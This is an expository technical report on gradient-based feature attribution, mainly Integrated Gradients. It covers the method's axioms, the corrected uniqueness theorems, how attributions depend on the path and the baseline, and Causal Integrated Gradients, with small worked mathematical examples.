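# Formal properties of gradient-based attribution and their tests on simple models

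## How attribution along a path works

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input with many features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a patient's record, and returns a number, such as the probability that the photograph shows a bird. An attribution method gives each feature a number, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Developers use these numbers to look for faults in the model. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) found in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

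Path methods start from a reference input, called the baseline, move step by step to the actual input, and add up the model's partial derivatives along the way. The best-known path method is Integrated Gradients (IG).

### Why the gradient at the input can fail

Let $F$ be the model's output, a function from $n$ features to one number, and let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the input. If $F$ is linear, with a coefficient $w_i$ for each feature, then $w_i x_i$ is an obvious measure of feature $i$'s contribution. A deep network has no such coefficients. The natural substitutes are its partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$ at the input, which early attribution methods used alone or multiplied by $x_i$.

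A derivative describes only what happens very close to the input, though. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

This function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the function's only feature must have caused the rise. But the function is flat at 2, so its derivative there is 0, and the derivative times the input is also 0.

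This flattening, called saturation, is common in trained classifiers. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) faded ImageNet photographs in from a uniform grey image and tracked the network's score for the labelled class. On average, the score had made 90% of its total change by 28% of the way to the full photograph for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. The gradient at the full photograph is therefore measured where the score is changing little.

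### Baselines, paths and the IG formula

The baseline, written $x'$, is an input meant to stand for the absence of the features: a black image, say, or a text whose word vectors are all zero. How to choose it is a large question of its own. A path is a smooth curve $\gamma(\alpha)$ that starts at the baseline when $\alpha = 0$ and reaches the input when $\alpha = 1$. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the curve is a sum with one term per feature, and integrating that rate recovers the whole change:

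$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\gamma_i'(\alpha)$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes along the path. A path method takes the $i$-th integral as the attribution of feature $i$. The attributions therefore sum to the change in output, a property called completeness.

IG uses the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Each feature then moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, which comes out of the integral:

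$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the saturation example, the point on the path is $2\alpha$. The derivative there is 1 while $\alpha < 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, so its integral over $\alpha$ is $1/2$. Multiplying by $x - x' = 2$ gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in output.

With more than one feature, the attributions can depend on the path. An example is $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The straight-line path gives each feature $1/2$. If $x_1$ moves first and $x_2$ second, the output does not change while $x_1$ moves, because $x_2$ is still 0, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Both results satisfy completeness.

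With one feature, a flat output means a zero derivative, but with several, large contributions can also cancel. For example, the output of $F = 5x_1 - 5x_2$ stays at 0 along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, while IG returns $5$ and $-5$. Miglani and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks. They split the IG integral at the point where the score had made 90% of its change. The attributions from the remaining, saturated stretch must sum to only 10% of the change, yet as a vector they were on average 2.5 times as long as those from the first stretch on Inception-v3, and about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long on the other two networks. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, likewise measured gradients roughly ten times larger than the output's rate of change along the path. IG therefore fixes the failure in the one-feature example, but on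 image networks much of its sum still comes from regions where the output hardly changes.

### From an integral to a sum

In practice, software usually approximates the integral with a sum over $B$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - x_i'}{B} \sum_{k=1}^{B} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{B}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The choice of step count $B$ affects the result. In the saturation example, an odd $B$ gives $(B-1)/B$. This is about 0.93 with $B = 15$ and 0 with $B = 1$, where the only point is the input itself and the method reduces to the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses 500 on an image classifier. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis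 and Belongie, 2024) uses 15, with a baseline computed for each image by making the model partly unlearn it.

Completeness lets us check computed attributions by comparing their sum with $F(x) - F(x')$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a continuously differentiable $F$, the gap between the two equals the numerical error of the total integral. The gap can be zero even when individual attributions are wrong, because overstating one feature can cancel understating another by the same amount.

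Mixture-of-experts language models can violate the condition on $F$. Each layer sends a word to a few of its many sub-networks, and a small change in the input can switch which ones. The output then jumps, and the derivatives along the path don't include the jump. Nguyen (2026) measured the completeness gap on such a model over 60 questions in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. The median gap was 56% of the output change at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. When Nguyen froze the choice of sub-networks along the path, the median gap fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. A bug is an unlikely explanation, because the same code recovered the exact answer on a linear model.

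### Which output to explain

A classifier offers several candidates for $F$. Its last layer produces a raw score, or logit, $z_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and training usually works with the logarithm of $p_c$. Their derivatives differ:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\, \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

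The logit's derivative leaves out the competing classes, so logit attributions can differ between models that assign the same probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of $g$ to every logit gradient. Suppose one two-class model has logits $x_1$ and $0$, and another has $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $5x_2$. They assign the same probabilities to every input, but IG on the first logit, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, gives $(1, 0)$ for the first model and $(1, 5)$ for the second. IG on the first class's probability gives about $(0.23, 0)$ for both.

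Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude from the same fact that path methods should generally explain probabilities rather than logits. The usual argument for logits is that softmax adds its own saturation. With two classes, the derivative of the probability carries a factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which is under 0.01 once $p_c$ reaches 0.99. This is a serious problem for the gradient at a single input where $p_c$ is near 1, but less so for a path method, which also collects gradients from points where $p_c$ is closer to 0.5. Miglani and colleagues note that the factor can even help by reducing the contribution of the saturated part of the path. A compromise is to subtract the average logit from $z_c$, which removes any common shift. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does this for the language model GPT-2, whose raw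 logits are around $-100$.

In practice, the attributions depend on which output is explained. Nguyen explained the same generated words through their logit, log-probability and probability, over 120 questions, and compared how the three ranked the words of the prompt. The rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of that disagreement may be numerical, since this was the mixture-of-experts model with the large completeness gap, but the formulas alone give reason to expect different rankings. The choice also affects whether the output rises along a path. Probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, but a logit can rise while the probability of its class falls, if another class's logit rises faster.

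Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ with values between 0 and 1, and Choi and colleagues also explain the class probability. Miglani and colleagues explain the logit. This report calls any of these outputs the score, written $F_c$ for class $c$.

### Variants of IG

Three variants of IG appear often in the literature. Expected Gradients averages IG over many baselines drawn from a distribution, often the training data. Guided IG (Kapishnikov et al.) changes only the features with the smallest absolute partial derivatives at each step (the lowest 10%, for example), so its path depends on the model. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Papers often shorten Guided IG to "GIG", which also stands for Generalized IG, an unrelated extension of IG to certain models with discontinuous outputs.

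### Allocation axioms and path properties

Attribution along a path requires choosing the path and deciding how to divide the change in output along it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that these two decisions should be kept separate. Under their assumptions, once the path is fixed, the path integral is the only way to divide the change that satisfies a short list of rules.

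Rules of this kind are allocation axioms. They include completeness and linearity, which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. An allocation axiom has to hold for every model in a stated class, and whether a method satisfies it must be settled by proof. Sarpong and Commey describe the claim that IG satisfies completeness as a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about some dataset or architecture. Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model's output jumps and the theorem doesn't cover such models.

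Choi and colleagues also want a path to have three features, which they list under the heading "Desirable Path Features" and do not call axioms. The baseline should lie within a set distance $\varepsilon$ of the input (proximity). The gradient should change slowly along the path and around it, which means small second derivatives (low curvature). The class score should never fall on the way from baseline to input, so $F_c(\gamma(s)) \le F_c(\gamma(t))$ whenever $s \le t$ (rising output). They reserve the phrase "game-theoretic properties" for completeness, linearity and the other rules that IG inherits from the theory of cost sharing.

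A second one-feature model shows that completeness does not require the output to rise along the path. Let $g(x) = e^{-(x-1)^2}$, a bell-shaped bump with its peak at 1, and keep the path and formula from the saturation example, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2. The output of $f$ never falls along this path, while the output of $g$ climbs from 0.37 to 1 and drops back to 0.37, so rising output holds only for $f$. Completeness holds for both models, since IG returns the exact change in output, which is 1 for $f$ and 0 for $g$. If the input is 1 instead of 2, rising output holds for $g$ as well.

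Trained networks vary in the same way. Choi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between position on the IG path and the model's confidence, where a score of 1 means the confidence rises at every step. The average was 0.88 for one of their six image networks and 0.28 for another. Completeness is proven for both networks, but whether the output rises along the path has to be checked for each model, baseline and input.

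## What the allocation axioms settle and what they leave open

Most of the allocation axioms come from economics, where economists use the same mathematics to divide the cost of a shared service among its users. Seven of the axioms recur in the literature on IG. In the table, $A_i(x, x', F)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for model $F$, input $x$ and baseline $x'$.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
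| Completeness | $\sum_i A_i(x,x',F) = F(x) - F(x')$. |
| Sensitivity (a) | If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i \neq 0$. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | If $F$ does not depend on feature $i$, then $A_i = 0$. |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same output for every input have the same attributions. |
| Linearity | $A_i(x,x',aF+bG) = a\,A_i(x,x',F) + b\,A_i(x,x',G)$. |
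| Symmetry | If swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x_i' = x_j'$, then $A_i = A_j$. |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's unit or zero point, in the input, the baseline and the model alike, leaves the attributions the same. |

Sundararajan and colleagues started from sensitivity (a) and implementation invariance because each method they wanted to replace fails one of them. The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a) on the saturation example, where the only feature gets an attribution of 0 although the output rises by 1. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions backwards through the network layer by layer, avoid this by using finite differences instead of derivatives. But the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences, so these methods fail implementation invariance and can give different attributions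 for two networks that compute the same function through different layers.

Implementation invariance concerns only the function being explained. The previous section described two classifiers with identical probabilities but different logits. IG gives their logits different attributions without violating the axiom, because the logits are different functions.

Affine scale invariance covers changes of unit. For example, converting the input, baseline and model from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change a temperature's attribution. IG satisfies the axiom because the conversion multiplies $x_i - x_i'$ by a constant and divides the partial derivative by the same constant. A nonlinear change of feature can change IG's attributions. Suppose a model computes the value of a square plot of land as its area times the price per unit of area, and both features go from 0 to 1. IG gives each 1/2. If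 the model takes the side length $s$ instead of the area, its output is $s^2 p$, and IG gives 2/3 to the side and 1/3 to the price, although the plot and its value are the same. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, explain that a nonlinear change of feature in effect changes the path.

### Completeness holds for any path

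Completeness follows from the chain rule, as in the previous section. The output's rate of change along the path is a sum with one term per feature, so the integrals of those terms add up to the total change in output. This holds for any piecewise smooth path, even one that bends, crosses itself or doubles back, provided that $F$ is continuously differentiable. If the path has corners, the argument applies to each smooth stretch, and the changes over the stretches add up to the total.

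The condition on $F$ matters more. Networks with ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$, have kinks where the derivative does not exist. A path can cross a kink without affecting IG, but IG can be undefined if the path runs along one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. IG is undefined here because the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the straight line between the two points. Moving the baseline to $(0.1, 0)$ makes IG defined and attributes the whole change of 0.9 to $x_1$, while moving it to $(0, 0.1)$ attributes the whole change to $x_2$.

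Implementation invariance, sensitivity (b) and linearity also follow from the formula, since a path integral uses $F$ only through its partial derivatives. However, linearity requires the path to be the same for every model, which is not the case for Guided IG. For $x_1x_2 + 2x_1$ on a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is smaller, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first and gives $(3, 0)$. The attribution for $-2x_1$ is $(-2, 0)$ on any path. By linearity, the attribution for their sum, $x_1x_2$, should be $(1, 0)$. But the same reasoning with $x_1x_2 + 2x_2$ and $-2x_2$ gives $(0, 1)$, so no attribution for $x_1x_2$ can satisfy linearity in both cases.

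### The uniqueness claim and its correction

Many methods satisfy completeness, and much of IG's appeal comes from the stronger claim that only methods like it satisfy all of the axioms. That claim goes back to Aumann and Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974). The Shapley value shares a group's earnings among a finite number of players, and Aumann and Shapley extended it to games with a continuum of players who each have a negligible effect. Economists turned the result into a rule for sharing costs. If user $i$ demands $x_i$ units of a service, and $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting all the demands, the rule scales all demands up together from zero and charges each user the marginal costs of their own demand along the way, which is the same calculation as IG with a baseline of zero.

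In 2004 Friedman showed that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of path methods over coordinate-monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. The Aumann-Shapley rule uses one such path, and the Shapley-Shubik method averages over $n!$ of them, one for each order in which the $n$ features can move one at a time.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) applied these methods to attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, but wrote only that they suspected an analogue of Friedman's theorem held there. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues stated the analogue as a proposition: any attribution method that always satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance must be a path method. They cited Friedman for the proof, on the grounds that cost sharing corresponds to attribution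 with the baseline fixed at zero.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that Friedman's theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. The theorem covers costs that never fall as demand grows and cost shares that are never negative, but a network's output can fall as a feature increases, and its attributions can be negative. Once negative attributions are possible, methods whose paths reverse also satisfy the four axioms.

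Their counterexample is the product $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The path goes up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first segment. It rises to 1 on the second, where only $x_1$ changes, so $x_1$ gets 1. It falls back to 0 on the third, where only $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets $-1$. A coordinate-monotone path would keep $x_2$ at 0 and give both features 0, so no average of such paths can produce $(1, -1)$.

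The counterexample is a path method, so it refutes the proposition only if "path method" means one with coordinate-monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues use this narrower meaning because Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths. The 2017 paper describes its paths as monotone in the text but omits the condition from its formal definition. The proposition might still be true if paths can reverse direction, and Lundstrom and colleagues leave a version of it as a conjecture.

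Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires every attribution to be zero or positive when the model is non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$, meaning that its output never falls along any coordinate-monotone path between them. They prove that, for continuously differentiable models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of coordinate-monotone path methods.

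The proof turns the attribution problem into a cost-sharing problem. It first shifts and reflects the axes so that the baseline is at zero and every feature increases on the way to the input. The partial derivatives of $F$ are bounded on the box between the baseline and the input, so adding a steep enough linear function $c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n$ makes the model non-decreasing. The new axiom then guarantees non-negative attributions, and Friedman's theorem applies. The linear function's attributions are the same on every path, so by linearity, subtracting them leaves an average of path methods for $F$. A further theorem extends the result to ReLU networks, provided that almost none of the paths run along kinks.

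Non-decreasing positivity seems reasonable for input features, because a negative attribution is hard to interpret if moving any feature towards its actual value never lowers the output. Paths that reverse direction also break sensitivity (a), which Sundararajan and colleagues derived from completeness. They argued that if only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, it must account for the whole change in output, but this assumes that the other features stay fixed along the path. On the path in the counterexample, the output of the model $x_1x_2 - x_1$ falls by 1, but $x_1$, the only feature that differs, receives an attribution of 0, and $x_2$ receives $-1$.

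Still, some methods in use have reversing paths. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) classes Guided IG as coordinate-monotone, but not Blur IG or the methods that follow a generative model's trajectory. A reversing path can move a pixel away from its starting value and back, and so give credit to a pixel that is identical in the baseline and the input. Lundstrom and colleagues see a use for reversing paths in attributing an output to neurons inside a network, because a neuron's activation can rise and then fall as an image fades in along the IG path.

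### Which axioms single out the straight line

The repaired theorem still allows a large family of methods, including IG and Shapley-Shubik. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that IG is not the only single-path method that satisfies symmetry, contrary to what Sundararajan and colleagues had argued. Symmetry applies only when two features have the same starting value and the same final value. With two features, a method could follow the straight line in that case, move $x_1$ first in every other case, and still satisfy the axiom.

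Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of axioms that only IG satisfies. In the table, a "baseline method" is any rule that assigns attributions based on an input, a baseline and a model.

| Starting class | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Single coordinate-monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
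| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All baseline methods | A rule for monomials, continuity under Taylor approximation |

In the first row, affine scale invariance closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. It forces every path to be a stretched copy of the path from $(0, \dots, 0)$ to $(1, \dots, 1)$. On that path all features start at 0 and end at 1, so symmetry applies to every pair and forces all the features to move together along the diagonal.

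Proportionality applies to models that depend only on the sum of their features. With a baseline of zero, it requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value. For $F = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ and input $(1, 3)$, the output is 64, and IG gives 16 and 48. Shapley-Shubik gives 19 and 45, which violates proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for the features of a model.

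The third row uses an axiom that compares the partial derivatives of two models. This axiom applies unchanged to analytic models, which equal their Taylor series near every point. For ReLU networks, the theorem also requires non-decreasing positivity or a modified version of the axiom.

The rule in the last row divides the value of a monomial in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a baseline of zero, $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the output and $x_2$ gets 1/101, whereas Shapley-Shubik gives them half each. Attributions for other analytic models follow from approximating those models with polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this proportional division equitable. The plot of land example is a reason for some caution, because its exponent depends on whether someone recorded the plot's side or its area.

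Sarpong and Commey warn that results of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance. This is too strong for the path, since only the first row assumes a path method. But adopting the more specialized axioms makes much of the same choice. For example, the rule for monomials is what IG gives on monomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that "it is unlikely that there is a single best attribution method", and cite a theorem that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. They suggest using their axioms to decide where IG is suitable. None of the axioms restricts the choice of baseline.

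### What a fixed path settles

If the path is given, much less is left to decide. Zhang and colleagues prove that the path integral is then the only acceptable way to divide the change in output. They define the trace of feature $i$ as

$$h_i(\alpha) = \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha),$$

the rate at which the feature contributes as the path advances. The proof rests on four assumptions:

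1. The attributions satisfy completeness.
2. A feature whose trace is zero all along the path gets zero.
3. The attribution of feature $i$ depends on the model only through $h_i$.
4. For each trace $h_i$ that occurs, the class of models contains another model $G$ with the same trace for feature $i$ and zero traces for all other features.

By the third assumption, feature $i$ gets the same attribution for $F$ and for $G$. All other features get zero for $G$, so by completeness feature $i$ gets the whole change in $G$ along the path. By the chain rule, that change is $\int_0^1 h_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$, so this must be the attribution of feature $i$. Zhang and colleagues also list linearity, continuity and independence from the speed of travel among their axioms, but this argument does not depend on them.

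The uniqueness proof depends most on the third assumption. A rule that divides the change at each step in proportion to the squared partial derivatives gives attributions that sum to the right total, but the assumption excludes it because each feature's share depends on the derivatives of the others. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a rule is no longer a coordinate-by-coordinate attribution, though this comes close to defining the kind of attribution they want. The fourth assumption can fail if the path crosses itself, because a smooth model has only one gradient at the crossing point. The path integral still exists, but the proof that it is the only option no longer applies.

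### Why the path still matters

The theorem allows path integrals that give different attributions for the same function. For the product $x_1x_2$, integrating from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ along the straight line gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, while integrating along the path that changes $x_1$ first gives $(0, 1)$.

To see where the difference comes from, take two coordinate-monotone paths between the same endpoints, one above the other in the plane. Let $u(x_1)$ and $l(x_1)$ be the values of $x_2$ on the upper and lower paths. Each path gives $x_1$ the integral of $\partial F/\partial x_1$ at the path's own height, so the difference in its attribution is

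$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \int \left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}\big(x_1, u(x_1)\big) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}\big(x_1, l(x_1)\big)\right] dx_1 = \iint_S \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\,dx_2\,dx_1,$$

where $S$ is the region between the paths. For $x_1x_2$ the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, and the region between the straight line and the lower path is a triangle of area 1/2. The straight line therefore gives $x_1$ exactly 1/2 more.

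The same calculation for $x_2$ gives the same integral with a minus sign, because completeness requires the attributions to have the same sum on both paths. Changing the path can move credit between features but cannot change the total.

An advertiser's spending, one of Sun and Sundararajan's applications, is a product of this kind because it equals the number of clicks times the cost per click. Suppose clicks rise from 100 to 200 and the cost per click from \$1 to \$2, so that spending rises from \$100 to \$400. The straight-line path attributes \$150 of the \$300 increase to each factor. A path that changes clicks first attributes \$100 to clicks and \$200 to the cost per click. The \$50 difference in each attribution equals the area between the two paths.

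This is a case of Stokes' theorem, which Ward and colleagues use for three features. The theorem equates the integral of a vector field around a closed loop with the flux of the field's curl through a surface bounded by the loop. Two paths with the same endpoints form a loop when one is followed out and the other back. For the credit of feature 1, the field has $\partial F/\partial x_1$ as its first component and zeros elsewhere. The components of its curl are, in order, zero, the mixed derivative of $F$ in $x_1$ and $x_3$, and minus the mixed derivative in $x_1$ and $x_2$.

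Only mixed derivatives appear, and these measure interactions, meaning how much the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The feature's own second derivative, $\partial^2 F/\partial x_1^2$, is absent, so a model can be strongly nonlinear in each feature without its attributions depending on the path.

The restriction to coordinate-monotone paths also matters because loops can make attributions arbitrarily large. Lundstrom and colleagues send a path clockwise around the unit square $n$ times before it follows the diagonal. Each circuit encloses an area of 1, so for $x_1x_2$ the attributions become $(1/2 + n,\ 1/2 - n)$, which still sum to 1. On coordinate-monotone paths, both attributions must lie between 0 and 1.

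In an additive model, $F(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, all mixed derivatives are zero. Along any path, feature $i$ gets

$$\int_0^1 f_i'\big(\gamma_i(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i').$$

Sun and Sundararajan show that the axioms fully determine the attributions for an additive model, even for methods that use no path. By linearity, the model can be split into its $n$ single-feature parts. In each part, the dummy axiom gives zero to every feature but one, and completeness gives that feature the whole change. Conversely, *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves that if a smooth model's attributions on a box-shaped region are independent of the path, then all its mixed derivatives vanish and the model is additive.

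IG and Shapley-Shubik still agree on some models with interactions. For $x_1x_2$, moving $x_1$ first shifts credit one way and moving $x_2$ first shifts the same amount back, so the Shapley-Shubik average equals IG's straight-line result. Ward and colleagues prove this for any additive model with products of two features added. Sun and Sundararajan had already proved more generally that the two methods agree for every input and baseline exactly when the model is an additive function plus products of different features, such as $x_1x_2x_3$. The output $s^2p$ from the land example falls outside this class because of the square, and IG gives $(2/3, 1/3)$ while Shapley-Shubik gives $(1/2, 1/2)$.

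The path can matter for ReLU networks even though their mixed derivatives are zero at almost every point. These networks are linear away from their kinks, but features interact at the kinks, and the smooth theorem does not apply. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. IG assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because it is the smaller feature all along the line, while Shapley-Shubik assigns 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

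### Causal Integrated Gradients and the dummy axiom

Some methods are designed to violate an axiom. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, drop the dummy axiom so that a feature can get credit for its influence on other features. Their main application is gene expression. A gene may code for a transcription factor, a protein that regulates other genes. If a model depends only on the activity of the regulated gene, IG assigns zero attribution to the transcription factor, although it may be the cause a biologist is looking for.

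The method needs a causal graph of the features. For each feature with causes in the graph, it also needs a function $s_i$ that predicts the feature from those causes. Let $r_i(\alpha)$ be the part of $\gamma_i(\alpha)$ that $s_i$ does not predict. The attribution in the basic version is

$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, r_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha + \sum_{j} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

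where the sum runs over the features that $i$ directly affects. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect.

Suppose the model is $F = x_2$, both features go from 0 to 1, and $x_1$ causes $x_2$ with $s_2(x_1) = 0.8x_1$. IG gives $(0, 1)$. Causal Integrated Gradients gives $(0.8, 0.2)$, so most of the credit goes to a feature that the model does not use.

The method evaluates the model at the same points as IG, on the straight line from baseline to input, although Michiels and colleagues describe it as routing the path along the causal graph. It differs from IG in how it divides the change along that line. By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, any such division must break at least one of their assumptions. This one breaks two, because $x_1$ has zero trace but a nonzero attribution, and that attribution depends on the model's derivative with respect to $x_2$.

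Completeness still holds, because any credit a feature loses goes to its causes. In tests on synthetic data with 100 steps, the numerical gap in completeness was 0.14% to 0.20% of the output change. Linearity and implementation invariance hold as long as the graph and the functions $s_i$ stay the same. Symmetry holds only for features with the same causes, the same effects and interchangeable prediction functions.

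Michiels and colleagues prove sensitivity (a) only for the direct effect, and the total attribution can violate it. Take $F = x_1 - x_2$ with $s_2(x_1) = x_1$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The direct effect of $x_1$ is 1 and its indirect effect is $-1$, so its total attribution is 0. The unchanged feature $x_2$ gets 1, because it should have risen with $x_1$ and something else must have kept it at 0.

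Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about building feature dependencies into attributions, and recommend it when the goal is to understand the process that generated the data. For a model $x_1 + x_2$ in which $x_1$ fully determines $x_2$, their method assigns $x_2$ zero attribution, although the model uses both features equally. A biologist searching for upstream causes may want this result. It would mislead someone checking which features a model uses, because a feature the model doesn't use can also receive a non-zero attribution.

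## Three meanings of monotonicity

Papers on path attribution use "monotonic" for a path on which no feature reverses direction, for a path along which the output never falls, and for attributions that respond in the right direction to the model or the input. The last meaning covers several allocation axioms. The table below lists three of them with the two path conditions. In the table, "always" means for every model on which IG exists.

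| Property | Requirement | Does IG have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-monotone path | No feature reverses direction between baseline and input. | Always |
| Rising output | The score never falls along the path. | Depends on the model, baseline and input |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If the output never falls along any coordinate-monotone path, no attribution is negative. | Always |
| Symmetric monotonicity | A feature with a larger partial derivative everywhere gets at least as much credit per unit of change. | Always |
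| Demand monotonicity | If the model never falls as feature $i$ grows, raising $x_i$ never lowers $A_i$. | On some models only |

### Paths on which no feature reverses

The IG path is a straight line, so each feature $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$ and cannot reverse direction. The path is therefore coordinate-monotone for any model.

A coordinate-monotone path keeps each feature between its starting value and its final value. If those two values are equal, the feature cannot move at all. Its speed $\gamma_i'(\alpha)$ is 0 throughout, and its attribution is

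$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\cdot 0 \; d\alpha = 0,$$

however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, every black pixel in the image gets exactly zero credit. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* calls this baseline blindness, and Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that has to recognize a blackbird.

IG with a black baseline also tends to give little credit to nearly black pixels, because it multiplies the average derivative by $x_i - x_i'$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.02 needs an average derivative 40 times as large as a pixel at 0.8 to get the same credit. When Choi and colleagues altered the brightness or saturation of photographs, IG with this baseline missed dark parts of the objects, such as the hull of a boat and the top of a boot.

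The two-pixel model $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$ shows what goes wrong. Its output is 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black. The input is $(1, 0)$, a dark shape on a light background. With a black baseline, IG returns $(1, 0)$, so the dark pixel gets no attribution, although turning it white would drop the output to 0. With a white baseline, only the dark pixel changes, so IG returns $(0, 1)$ and the light pixel gets none. Averaging the two attributions gives each pixel 1/2.

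Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages over black and white baselines in this way. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses random baselines, drawing each colour value from a standard normal distribution and clipping it to the range from $-1$ (black) to 1 (white). About 16% of the values are exactly black, so a black pixel still gets zero attribution from some draws, but hardly ever from all 16 draws that the method averages.

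Letting features reverse can also give the dark pixel credit, but it breaks sensitivity (a). The previous section's example path goes up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. On that path, the dark pixel gets the whole change in $x_1(1 - x_2)$, and the light pixel gets 0 even though it is the only feature that differs from the black baseline.

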